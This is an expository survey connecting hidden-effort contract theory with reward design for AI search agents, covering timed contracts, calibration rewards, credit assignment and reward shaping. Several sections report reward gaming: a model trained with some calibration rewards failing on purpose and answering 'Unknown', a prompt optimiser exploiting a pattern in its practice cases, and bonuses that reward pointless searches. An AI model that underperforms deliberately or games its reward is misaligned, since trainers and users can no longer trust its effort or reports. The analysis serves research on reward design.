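The formal result covers a narrower set of cases than the example. Write λ₁⁺ and λ₀⁺ for the chance per period of evidence favouring state 1, when the true state is 1 and when it is 0. Write λ₁⁻ and λ₀⁻ for the same chances of evidence favouring state 0. The prior for state 1 is p and each period of effort costs c. The conditions are:

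- **Prior.** p is below 1/2, so finding nothing pushes the agent further towards the state that it already thinks more likely.
- **Sufficient incentive.** λ₁⁺ − λ₀⁺ is at least (c + κ₀)/p for some fixed κ₀ above zero. The most that one period of work can add to the agent's expected reward at the start is p(λ₁⁺ − λ₀⁺), so this condition makes the work worth its cost with something to spare.
- **Noisy evidence.** All four chances lie between two fixed positive bounds, so either kind of evidence can turn up in either state.
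- **Slow drift.** λ₁⁺ + λ₁⁻ is larger than λ₀⁺ + λ₀⁻, but by less than some small number ε, so each empty period lowers the agent's belief in state 1 only slightly.
- **Sufficient horizon.** The deadline is late enough that the agent runs out of incentive before it runs out of time.

Li and Libgober prove that for any prior, cost, margin κ₀ and bounds of this kind, there is an ε small enough that every single-report contract draws out strictly less effort than the best timed contract does.

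Their proof uses what they call a *myopic-incentive contract*. In each period, a correct claim for state 1 earns 1, and a correct claim for state 0 earns q/(1 − q), where q is the no-news belief at the start of that period. Wrong claims earn nothing. This is the V-shaped scoring rule with its kink moved every period to the agent's current belief, which gives the strongest incentive for the next period alone. As q falls, the reward for claiming state 0 falls too, which slightly weakens the incentive. The contract is therefore not usually the best one, but it comes close under slow drift.

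The gap can be calculated by hand in an example with invented numbers. Suppose the prior probability of fraud is 0.4 and the cost per period is 0.025. In each period, a fraudulent company yields a red flag with probability 0.2 and a reassuring document with probability 0.1. For an honest company, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.19. The chance of finding nothing is therefore 0.70 at a fraudulent company and 0.71 at an honest one, so an empty period barely changes the estimated probability of fraud.

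In a single-report contract that pays 1 for a correct claim of fraud, the agent starts work only if a correct claim of honesty pays at least 0.56. Otherwise it does better to claim fraud without looking. But it is willing to work in a 34th period only if a correct claim of honesty pays at most 0.48. No single reward meets both conditions, and single-report contracts can sustain a search of at most 27 periods. The myopic-incentive contract keeps the agent working for all 34 periods by gradually lowering the payment for a correct claim of honesty from 0.67 in the first period to 0.42 in the last.

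In practice these seven additional periods hardly matter. The agent goes 27 periods without a finding in about one in 12,000 investigations, and in all the others it does the same work under both contracts. Slow drift tends to have this effect because the agent has almost certainly found something by the time a run of empty periods would appreciably change its beliefs. Even in the ten-period example, where the drift is much faster, the chance of ten empty periods is only about 1.2%.

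Li and Libgober measure success by how long the agent would search if it kept finding nothing, and they acknowledge that the value of a longer search depends on the decision. In their example, the principal changes course only if the belief drops below a threshold. A reassuring document can push the belief that low in the first period beyond the single-report limit, but not before. A single report is therefore worthless to the principal, while a timed contract has some value. The ratio of their values is infinite, but the timed contract's value can still be very small.

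The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Li and Libgober also find a gap in the ten-period example, even though its prior is above 1/2, its drift is much faster, and one of its chances, 1/3, is above the ceiling of 1/4 used in the proof. The theorems do not cover the wide range of investigations between these conditions and the three cases in which a single report is enough. For those investigations, the principal can compare the two kinds of contract numerically.

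The length of the search also matters. With only two periods there is never a gap, whatever the evidence looks like, because the principal can keep the first period's offers open in the second. An agent that meant to idle through the second period could already have taken one of those offers in the first, so keeping them open doesn't make idling more attractive.

### Rewards that depend on chance

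All these contracts set in advance the reward for each claim at each date. A principal could also choose new terms at random partway through and announce them. Li and Libgober find that this doesn't help if the aim is to guarantee that the agent searches for a given length of time, but it can make some searches last longer than any fixed contract could.

In their example, the only evidence is conclusive red flags, which appear at a rate λ at fraudulent companies and never at honest ones. The agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct claim of honesty and r for a correct claim of fraud. If it keeps finding nothing, it stops when its belief in fraud falls to c/(λr). With c/λ at 0.2, it stops at a belief of 0.25 when r is 0.8 and at 0.20 when r is 1, so a higher r prolongs the search once it is under way. But when the prior for fraud is high, a high r gives the agent an incentive to claim fraud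 on the first day, so the best fixed contract has to keep r below 1.

The randomised version starts with r slightly lower than in the best fixed contract. Halfway through the planned search, r rises with a very small probability, drops to zero with a somewhat larger but still small probability, and otherwise stays the same. The rise is too unlikely to be worth idling for, and an agent that idles also risks losing the reward for claiming fraud. If r rises, the agent searches longer than it would under the fixed contract.

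This could help a principal who cares only about very strong evidence. But it requires a draw that both sides can see and a principal who will stick to the result, so Li and Libgober consider fixed contracts more practical.

### Telling good forecasters from bad ones

Dated reports can also help a principal learn how able the agent is. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2017) studies an employer who watches a forecaster through one election and then decides whether to hire. The model does not include effort. The forecaster receives a private signal about the result in each period, and a good forecaster's signals are right more often than a bad one's. Both types of forecaster want the job and will report whatever helps them get it.

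If the employer cannot randomize the hiring decision, the best method is to ask for one prediction at a well-chosen date and hire the forecaster if it is right. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time and a bad one's 60%, and each predicts whatever most of its signals indicate. After one signal, their chances of a correct prediction differ by 20 percentage points. The difference grows to 24.8 points after three signals and 26.0 after five, then shrinks to 25.6 after seven, because with enough signals even a bad forecaster gets the answer right. The employer should therefore ask after the fifth signal and ignore anything the forecaster says later.

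Deb and colleagues find that offering more than one prediction date helps when the employer can hire with a probability between 0 and 1. With three periods and the same forecasters, the best scheme lets the forecaster predict after two signals and be hired for certain if correct, or wait for the third and be hired with probability 5/6 if correct. A forecaster whose first two signals agree has no reason to wait, since the third cannot change its prediction. A forecaster whose signals conflict loses nothing by waiting. Good forecasters get two matching signals more often, so they get the better reward more often. The more complicated scheme raises the difference in hiring rates only slightly, from 24.8 points to 25.3.

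As in the fraud contracts, an early correct claim earns more than a late one. Deb and colleagues also prove that this advantage disappears if the forecaster submits all its reports at the end. The employer then does no better than if it asked for a single final prediction, even if it can randomise. In Li and Libgober's model, rewards are graded from the outset because a reward can be a probability of receiving an endorsement.

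### Committing to a finding

The timed contract works because the agent commits to a claim on a particular date and cannot revise it. A final report containing a full diary of what the agent found and when would not have the same effect, because the agent would write the diary after seeing everything and, in Li and Libgober's model, could freely invent the dates.

More frequent updates do not help by themselves either. The model allows at most one finding, so any contract, however many messages it involves, is equivalent to a changing list of offers from which the agent chooses once. A weekly message that nothing has turned up yet does not affect what the agent is paid. The principal only needs to record when the agent makes its claim and apply the terms in force on that date.

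A principal may not need to pay for reports at all if it can observe more than a claim and the eventual truth. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) considers a firm that hires a scientist to develop a drug. The firm can observe and pay for the drug's success, but only the scientist sees promising results along the way. The best contract pays a bonus for success that depends on the date and not on any reported finding. The bonus rises during a research stage, then drops to a low, constant level at which only a scientist with a promising result keeps working.

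Reports don't affect pay here because a scientist with good news can hide it and keep working for the higher bonus. The firm would have to match that bonus to get the news, so it gains nothing by asking. Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether a grant continues but generally sets the yearly amounts in advance.

The problem also changes when the agent cannot fake evidence. In *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026), an expert starts with a private opinion and may look for proof, which it can withhold but not fabricate. The buyer's best contract pays only for proof that the expert hands over, and the amounts don't depend on the opinion the expert gave at the start. The buyer still asks for that opinion because it helps the buyer decide what to do when no proof arrives.

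## How well does the theory of hidden effort fit a trained AI agent?

In Li and Libgober's model, an agent that works for Z periods and receives a reward r has a payoff of r − cZ, where the cost per period, c, is always positive. The standard reward for search agents subtracts nothing for work. Search-R1 gives a correct answer the same score after one search as after ten, so c is zero in its reward, even though someone pays for the computing.

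### What effort costs a model

Most of the problem disappears if effort doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. Li and Libgober's agent continues if it expects further work to raise its reward by at least as much as the effort subtracts from its payoff. Under a single final report, more evidence can't lower the expected reward, because the agent can always ignore it. An agent that loses nothing by working is therefore willing to search until the deadline under any single-report contract, and the principal doesn't need reports along the way. Rewards that fall over time could even do harm, since the agent might stop early to claim an offer before it expires.

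Being willing to search is a weak condition, however, because it includes indifference. Liu and Saona note that an agent is indifferent when the cost of information equals the gain from it. In the company review, the reward for a correct guess gave a gain of exactly zero, so an agent would be indifferent even if the review had no cost. Li and Libgober break ties in favour of more work, but a training algorithm has no such rule. Under the correct-guess reward, the smallest cost would lead the agent to skip the review, while the quadratic rule's gain of 0.03 would still outweigh that cost.

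Trainers often add a penalty to the reward, as MASH does for excessive searching. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared MASH with plain Search-R1 on several small models. On one set of factual questions, the penalty raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.0% but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's from 45.7% to 36.3%. The paper reports no search counts for these runs, so it is unclear how much of either change came from searching less.

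Discounting works differently from a fixed penalty. If each step multiplies the final score by 0.9, an agent with a 50% chance of being right gains from another step only if it raises that chance above 55.6%. An agent with a 90% chance would only break even if the step made it certain. A discount therefore discourages one last check of an answer that is probably right.

Effort itself can also earn the agent reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* lists a method called ReZero that rewards repeated searches. Each retry earns a constant fraction of what the previous one earned, so at a fraction of 0.9, three retries earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Like LexiHorizon's bonus for tool calls, this can reward an agent for searching after it has its answer.

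A limit on the number of turns acts like the deadline in the theory. A limit on context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is closer to a cost, because each retrieved page uses space that a later page or the answer might need. There can also be a penalty for running out. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, an answer cut off by the token limit scores zero.

### What the trainer cannot see

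The trainer of a search agent, unlike the principal in the theory, can read every query and so could require the agent to make ten searches. But the agent could meet that requirement with ten pointless searches, because the record of queries does not show whether a search was worth making.

*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) tries to estimate the worth of a search. It scores each search by how much more reliable the model's conclusion seems with the retrieved evidence than without it. A search that raises reliability from 0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.2, even though the conclusion is still doubtful, while one that raises it from 0.95 to 0.96 scores only 0.01.

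This score penalises evidence that lowers the model's confidence, which is sometimes the most useful kind. In the company review, the suspicious finding that could have stopped the purchase lowered the agent's probability that the accounts were honest from 0.9 to 0.6. If reliability means the chance that the likelier answer is right, that finding scores −0.3 and a clean one scores +0.1. Weighted by how often each occurs, these scores average zero, so the review earns no more here than under the correct-guess reward.

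The theory's hidden effort fits a customer better than a trainer, because a customer may see only the finished report.

### Language models in hidden-effort games

The theory also assumes that the agent works out which behaviour earns the most reward and then does it. Malenfant tested this on eighteen language models in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each of two agents has a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, but doing so incurs a query cost and means giving up a local task worth 0.35. That agent can then post a warning for the case's owner.

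In one version, a scripted partner always does its part, so the tested model's query alone decides whether the team succeeds. If the model receives a share α of the value of success and a query costs k, querying changes its payoff by α − 0.35 − k. A self-interested agent should therefore query when its share is above 0.35 + k, which is 45% at a query cost of 0.10. Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model at different shares and costs. Three models switched close to the predicted point:

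| Model | Queries with a share 0.05 below the boundary | At the boundary | 0.05 above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Two others, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every setting. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it correctly identified the better-paying action whenever Malenfant asked. In their written reasons, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. Opus queried in 46.3% of all the cases where querying lowered its payoff, but in only 14.8% of those just below the boundary. It must have queried more often when the loss was larger, which is the opposite of what a calculating agent would do.

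The same models behaved differently when both players were language models and had to write and use the warnings themselves. Fable's query rate fell from 55.6% when queries were free to 5.6% at a cost of 0.15. Sol still queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would stop querying once the cost rose above 0.15, even if it expected its partner to query. At 0.30, the pair does equally well whether both query or neither does, so Sol seems to have acted in the pair's interest rather than its own.

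Malenfant gave all these models the payoffs in a prompt and had not trained them on those payoffs. The results are good evidence that current models can calculate a best response, but they provide little evidence about whether training on a reward produces an agent that does so.

Malenfant's automatic prompt optimiser comes closer to training, because it revised a model's instructions according to its score. In the optimiser's practice cases, the option with the highest visible value was the unsafe one. Muse's new instructions were to assume this and take the next-best option without querying. This policy was better under the game's scoring, because a pair that queries and succeeds scores 0.55 at the standard query cost, while a pair that spots the pattern can also complete the local tasks and score 1.

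When Malenfant removed the pattern, Muse's success with the optimised prompt fell from 100% to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time with the pattern removed and 100% with it reversed. The optimiser had found a best response to its practice cases, but not to the problem Malenfant had in mind. It didn't always find a best response even to the practice cases. Two of the three prompts it produced for Opus relied on the pattern, but the third had the model query every time, which earned roughly half the available score.

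Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, builds sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options. It replays each case with and without the query and gives credit only if querying scores higher throughout the set. With CREDIT's instructions, Muse queried every time and always succeeded, whichever pattern the cases followed. But in the replays, querying beat the best alternative in only 41% of opportunities under the original pattern and 7% under the reversed one, so Muse was also querying when the query was useless.

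*Contracting for LLM Delegation* uses an agent that does learn from its own rewards, though it is not a language model. It is a bandit algorithm, which tries a fixed set of options and keeps track of what each one earns. For each batch of maths questions it chooses a cheap or a capable language model and one of 21 token budgets. Its payoff is a share α of the accuracy score, minus the cost of the tokens. Accuracy after x tokens roughly follows

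M × (1 − e^(−k(x − b))),

where M is the model's highest possible accuracy, k is how quickly it gets there and b is the number of tokens it uses before any correct answers appear. If each token costs c, the best budget is b + ln(αMk/c)/k.

With the values fitted for Llama 3.2 3B, the capable model in one pair, the optimal effort is about 660 tokens at a share of one half and about 800 at the full share. Doubling the reward increases effort by only about a fifth and raises accuracy from roughly 74% to 78%. For this pair, the theory predicts that the agent does better with the cheaper model below a share of 0.367, and the bandit switched at 0.409 after 2,000 rounds. Most other pairs came within 10–15% of the prediction.

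Reinforcement can evidently lead to a best response when an agent has 42 options and tries them many times. The bandit also had a formula taken from the theory's solution, and a plainer version took longer to learn. A search agent can write any query, so it has far more options and will never try most of them.

In a smaller test, three prompted language models replaced the bandit and were given a record of the last twenty rounds. All three chose the capable model more often as their share rose, though two also chose it too often when their share was low. All three bought fewer tokens than would have maximized their payoff, so a principal relying on the theory would have expected more effort than it got.

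### Does an agent inherit its provider's thrift?

Even if the training reward doesn't include the cost of the agent's work, the company that runs the model still has to pay it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that it is useful to model an AI agent as maximising what the user pays minus what the work costs. Most providers are for-profit companies that face this trade-off, and they may pass it on to their agents by design or through training.

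Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main evidence is a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. They report that Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to letting the model decide how long to think and adding an effort setting that defaulted to medium. These changes saved tokens and reduced delays, but users got worse results on hard tasks.

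This one case supports only part of the argument. The company chose the medium default, which would reduce effort even in a model with no tendency to conserve it. To show that the model itself had developed that tendency, an experiment would have to hold such settings fixed and find that the model still stopped early when further work was worthwhile.

A provider doesn't always gain from doing less work, either. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that charging by the token can reward wordiness, while a flat subscription can reward cutting quality to save money. They recommend paying for performance, but checking performance can itself be expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a cheap check and adding an expensive one only when the first result warrants it. In an example with three older OpenAI models, the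 best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. A stronger model helps judge short answers, and the contract pays $0.47 for those that pass. The customer does 14% better than with the best contract based on length alone.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Scoring rules have also become training rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer along with its confidence q that the answer is right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

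reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of p. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two documents. They supplied eight paragraphs per question and often left out one or both of the relevant ones. The model trained with RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for the model rewarded for correctness alone. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness-only reward. On six other datasets, it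 was 0.21 and 0.46, respectively.

A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applied Brier-type rewards to an agent whose steps succeeded only 5.7% of the time. Training cut its average Brier penalty from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but predicting a 5.7% chance of success every time would have scored about 0.054. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare, although the agent also became somewhat better at ranking its chances early in a task.

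RLCR needs a bounded scoring rule. Suppose the logarithmic rule replaces the Brier penalty, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln(q) and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest attempt with an even chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln(0.5), or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Raising the bonus for correctness doesn't fully solve this, because at a low enough chance of success, trying harder still raises the expected penalty more than the expected bonus. With a bounded rule, a large enough bonus always makes trying harder worthwhile.

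In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards and found that the weights matter too. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed.

| Reward | Giving up pays when the chance of being right is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
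|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the last two rewards, the model could increase its reward by failing on purpose and admitting it. Late in training, some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The proportional drop in accuracy was largest on hard questions, as expected if the model gives up where its chances are worst.

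The model's behaviour elsewhere fits a calculating agent less well. On one set of maths problems, doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy questions that the correctness-only model got right 53% of the time. A calculating agent would have kept answering the questions it had a better than even chance of getting right. On another set, the same reward left accuracy on hard problems almost unchanged, at 32%. The model could have earned more by giving up there, unless it nearly always solved some of those problems and nearly always failed the rest.

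RLCR itself did much worse with search agents. Xuan and colleagues found that training a model to search made it more confident in its wrong answers. On one dataset, its average confidence when wrong rose from 0.88 without search to 0.95 after training. They suggest this happens because a search engine almost always returns something, which the agent treats as support. When they trained three search agents with RLCR's rule, accuracy was lower than Search-R1's in eight of nine comparisons, in one case 22.3% compared with 43.1%.

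Xuan and colleagues blame an overlap in the rewards: under RLCR, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. This could mislead an overconfident agent. If the agent is right 40% of the time but claims 95% confidence, its average reward is −0.14. Stating 40% would raise that to 0.16, but giving up with zero confidence would also raise it, to 0. An agent that calculated its expected reward would state 40%, but training may reinforce whichever option the model happens to try.

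Their alternative reward scores every right answer at least 1 point above every wrong one and adjusts for confidence within each group. Its accuracy was higher than Search-R1's in six of the nine comparisons and less than one percentage point lower in the other three, and its calibration was better in all nine.

In theory, these rewards should also change how much an agent searches. RLCR's expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising that chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, compared with 0.10 under a correctness-only reward. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. If searches are penalized, RLCR should encourage an agent to check answers that are probably right and to abandon questions that look hopeless.

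No published study seems to have tested this prediction. Damani et al. and Tan et al. gave their models the documents or set them maths problems, so the models had nothing to search for. Xuan et al. trained search agents, but they report accuracy and calibration, not how many searches the agents made.

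## Does feedback on each step teach more than feedback on the answer?

Even a well-calibrated reward for the final answer arrives only once, however many steps led to it. Suppose an agent follows a suspicious payment through a company's records in ten steps. At the fourth step, it opens the accounts of the wrong subsidiary. The other nine steps are sensible, but the agent misses the fraud and scores 0. That score contains no information about which step was the mistake. Working out how much each step contributed to a result is called the *credit-assignment problem*.

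The simplest outcome-only training doesn't distinguish the steps that caused a failure from the ones that didn't. Suppose a failed attempt has nine sensible steps and one bad one. If some other attempts at the same question succeed, training makes all ten steps less likely.

These errors partly cancel over many attempts. Suppose an attempt has ten steps, each independently correct 90% of the time, and the answer is right only if every step is. About 35% of attempts then succeed. After the usual adjustment for the group's average and standard deviation, each step gets +1.37 in a successful attempt and −0.73 in a failed one. Correct steps fall in failed attempts 61% of the time, so they average only +0.08, while mistakes always get −0.73. Training therefore pushes in the right direction on average, but the model needs many attempts before such a small effect stands out from the noise.

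### Comparing attempts in groups

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this way of scoring attempts against each other, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The previous standard method trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict from each point in an attempt how well the attempt would turn out. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt's score with the group's average instead. This saves a lot of memory and computation but gives up the point-by-point predictions.

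*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO for step rewards. A grader scores every step, and the trainer adjusts each score by subtracting the average over all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Each step's total is the sum of the adjusted scores from that step to the end of the attempt. Suppose the grader marks each step 1 or 0 and 90% of the group's steps are right, so a right step's adjusted score is +0.33 and a wrong one's is −3. In the ten-step search, the mistaken fourth step gets a total of −1, and the six steps after it get between +0.33 and +2. The second and third steps also get negative totals, −0.33 and −0.67, because their sums include the mistake's score.

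How often outcome-only GRPO gets a group with identical scores, and so learns nothing from it, depends heavily on how reliable the individual steps are:

| Chance that each step goes right | Chance of a right answer after ten steps | Chance that sixteen attempts all score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 16% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 98% |

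*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This avoids updates on uninformative groups, but the model still learns nothing from questions it always fails.

Step feedback can help distinguish between failed attempts, because they may differ in how many of their steps were useful. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked an existing model one yes-or-no question about each step and added its standardised answers to the usual score. They found that the answers identified useful steps in failed attempts. On household tasks and web shopping, the trained agents stopped taking idle actions and explored instead of looping.

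### Recovering step rewards from totals

In principle, a learner can often work out the step rewards for itself. If two attempts differ in only one step and their totals differ by 0.1, that step accounts for the difference. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, apply this idea to a fixed collection of past attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. They fit a model of step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. The model then fills in the missing step rewards, and any algorithm that needs them can use the data. The error this adds when estimating a policy's value is at most on the order of

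H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, M the number of step-reward functions the learner considers and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The remaining term, C, measures how well the data cover the policy.

The guarantee requires that the total reward be the sum of the step rewards and that the true step rewards be among the M candidates. It also requires adequate coverage, which means that each action the policy would take in a given situation must appear in the data at least 1/C times as often as the policy would take it. Suppose a search has ten steps with two options each, and the data choose between them at random. Any particular choice appears in half the attempts, so C is 2, while any particular sequence of ten choices appears in only one attempt in 1,024. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough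 for learning from outcomes, which researchers had generally thought required coverage of whole sequences.

They conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the difference more exactly. To get within ε of the best policy, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts if it sees only the total reward for each attempt, compared with H³/ε² if it sees the reward for each step. No algorithm can avoid this extra factor of H, so a ten-step search needs roughly ten times as many attempts when only total rewards are available.

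Coverage is harder for a language model because its "situation" normally includes the whole transcript so far. Two attempts that begin with different queries can then never reach the same situation later, so covering the last step requires covering nearly every whole attempt. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but C can be so large that the theorem guarantees little about either.

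The theorem also compares feedback on a total reward with feedback on the step rewards that make it up. A score of 1 or 0 for the final answer fits this model if the whole reward belongs to the last step, but then step feedback is the same as outcome feedback by definition. A person who marks the fourth step as a mistake adds information that isn't in the answer's score, so an experiment in which such marks help would not contradict the theorem.

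### When the agent gathers its own data

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) ask the same question about an agent that has to explore. They show that learning from each attempt's total reward takes at most about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. This result assumes that a single mix of experiences would cover, in reasonable proportion, anything that any candidate policy might do. It also assumes that the learner's candidate functions include the true rewards and values, as well as the estimates the learner makes along the way.

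However, an exploring agent cannot safely fit the step rewards first and plan afterwards. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the first step is worth 0.20, and the second is worth 0.20 under option A and 0.19 under option B. Under a rival explanation, the first step is worth 0, and the second is worth 0.38 under A and 0.39 under B. The total for B is 0.39 under both explanations. An agent that has tried only B and settles on the rival explanation will keep choosing B and never discover that A gives 0.40. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and values together and favouring optimistic combinations, which leads it to try A.

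Without the coverage condition, the gap between outcomes and steps can become exponential. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the agent picks a direction in a space of d dimensions and tries to match a hidden one. The first step's reward rises as the choice gets closer to the target:

(1 + closeness + bonus) / 3.

The second step's reward falls by the same amount:

(1 − closeness) / 3.

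The total is (2 + bonus)/3, and the bonus is zero unless the choice is exactly right, so every wrong choice gets the same total of 2/3. Step rewards also let the agent see whether it is getting closer to the right choice. With d = 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million options, and an agent that sees only totals has to try a substantial share of them. With step rewards, the number of attempts grows only with d², which is 10,000 here.

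Few real searches would have steps that cancel so neatly. Another hard case from Ren and Xie, in which an attempt earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, is closer to scoring a final answer. They prove that a learner with a fixed set of outcome-labelled attempts may need a number of them that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their lower bound for getting within one eighth of the best policy is 256 attempts for ten steps and 268 million for thirty. In the simplest such case, with two options per step, one attempt with every step graded would reveal all the right choices.

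Search agents usually face a less severe problem, because they can recover from a bad query and a pretrained model does far better than choosing at random. The table of group scores shows how much the model's initial reliability matters. Outcome feedback is noisy but usable when each step is 90% reliable, but at 50% the model succeeds too rarely to learn much from it.

### Step rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

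Adding rewards for steps can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to avoid this, called *potential-based shaping*. The trainer assigns each point in the investigation a number, its potential, such as an estimate of the agent's chance of eventually answering correctly. The added reward for each step is the change in potential it causes.

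Write Φ₁ for the potential before the first step, Φ₂ for the potential before the second, and so on. Let R be the score for the final answer. Over H steps, the agent's total reward is

R + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + … + (Φ_{H+1} − Φ_H) = R + Φ_{H+1} − Φ₁.

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the trainer sets the final potential Φ_{H+1} to zero, the total shaped reward is R − Φ₁. Φ₁ depends only on the question, so the agent cannot affect it, and whatever maximises R also maximises the shaped reward.

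Suppose an agent's estimated chance of success starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6, drops to 0.4 after a bad query and then climbs to 0.9. Each step earns the change in the estimate, so the three steps earn +0.1, −0.2 and +0.5. A right answer then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, for a total of 0.5, while a wrong answer earns −0.9, for a total of −0.5. Any other route to the same answer would give the same total. If the trainer forgot to reset the estimate to zero at the end, a wrong answer given when the estimate was 0.9 would bring the total to 0.4, and the agent would gain by looking confident.

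The cancellation also limits what shaping can do. In the fraud example with a penalty of 0.01 per batch, the best behaviour was to stop after four empty batches. An agent with a shaped reward might learn this faster, but it would still stop after four. A principal who wants it to stop after ten has to change the underlying reward.

Shaping can have no effect on learning. If a trainer adds up the shaped rewards and gives GRPO only one total per attempt, every attempt at a question has the same Φ₁ subtracted, and comparing each total with the group's average cancels it. The step rewards matter only if the algorithm attaches them to individual steps. *DeepSeekMath*'s method does this, but it also subtracts the group's average from each step's reward. Longer attempts have that average subtracted more times, so when attempts differ in length, the shaping terms no longer cancel exactly.

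A common alternative is to reward the chance of success itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's reward as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a right answer, and sums these rewards over all steps. An agent with a 90% chance of success then gets 0.9 for each additional step, before any discounting, even if the step achieves nothing. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a step's *advantage* over any reference policy, even a poor one, avoids this kind of problem. The advantage is how much the step raises the expected final score compared with what the reference policy would achieve on average from the same point. If the potential is the reference policy's chance of success, a step's average shaping reward equals its advantage.

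Step rewards other than shaping are also safe if, at every point, any action that maximises the total step reward from there onwards also maximises the expected final outcome. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives this as the general condition. The individual step rewards can be wrong as long as it holds.

Rewarding only immediate progress can discourage an agent from taking useful steps. Suppose an agent can detect fraud only by comparing a ledger with a bank statement, and either document alone is uninformative. The agent starts with a 50% chance of being right, and each step's reward is the increase in that chance minus 0.05 per document read. Reading the first document then earns −0.05, and reading the second earns +0.45. An agent rewarded only for each step's immediate gain never opens the first document. If the trainer also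 credits the first step with a fraction γ of the second step's reward, reading the first document becomes worthwhile once γ exceeds about 0.11.

Wu and colleagues tested this with small models trained to identify a hidden target. The models could consult tools of known reliability, but each use reduced the reward for a right answer. The tasks were simple enough that the best policy could be calculated exactly. Models rewarded for the outcome behaved most like this policy. Models rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a short-sighted rule that judges each tool by what it would contribute on its own. A shaped reward kept models close to the best policy, even with some disturbance added to the reward.

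As γ increased, the models switched from mostly short-sighted to mostly optimal choices between 0.5 and 0.7. The ordering condition held in every test case once γ reached a value between 0.9 and 0.95, and raising it further changed little. A pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between outcome and immediate-progress rewards when given descriptions of the tools in ordinary English. These are unusually direct results about how rewards affect evidence gathering. But the trainer could calculate each step's progress from known probabilities, which isn't possible for an ordinary web search.

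### Choosing among answers and training a model

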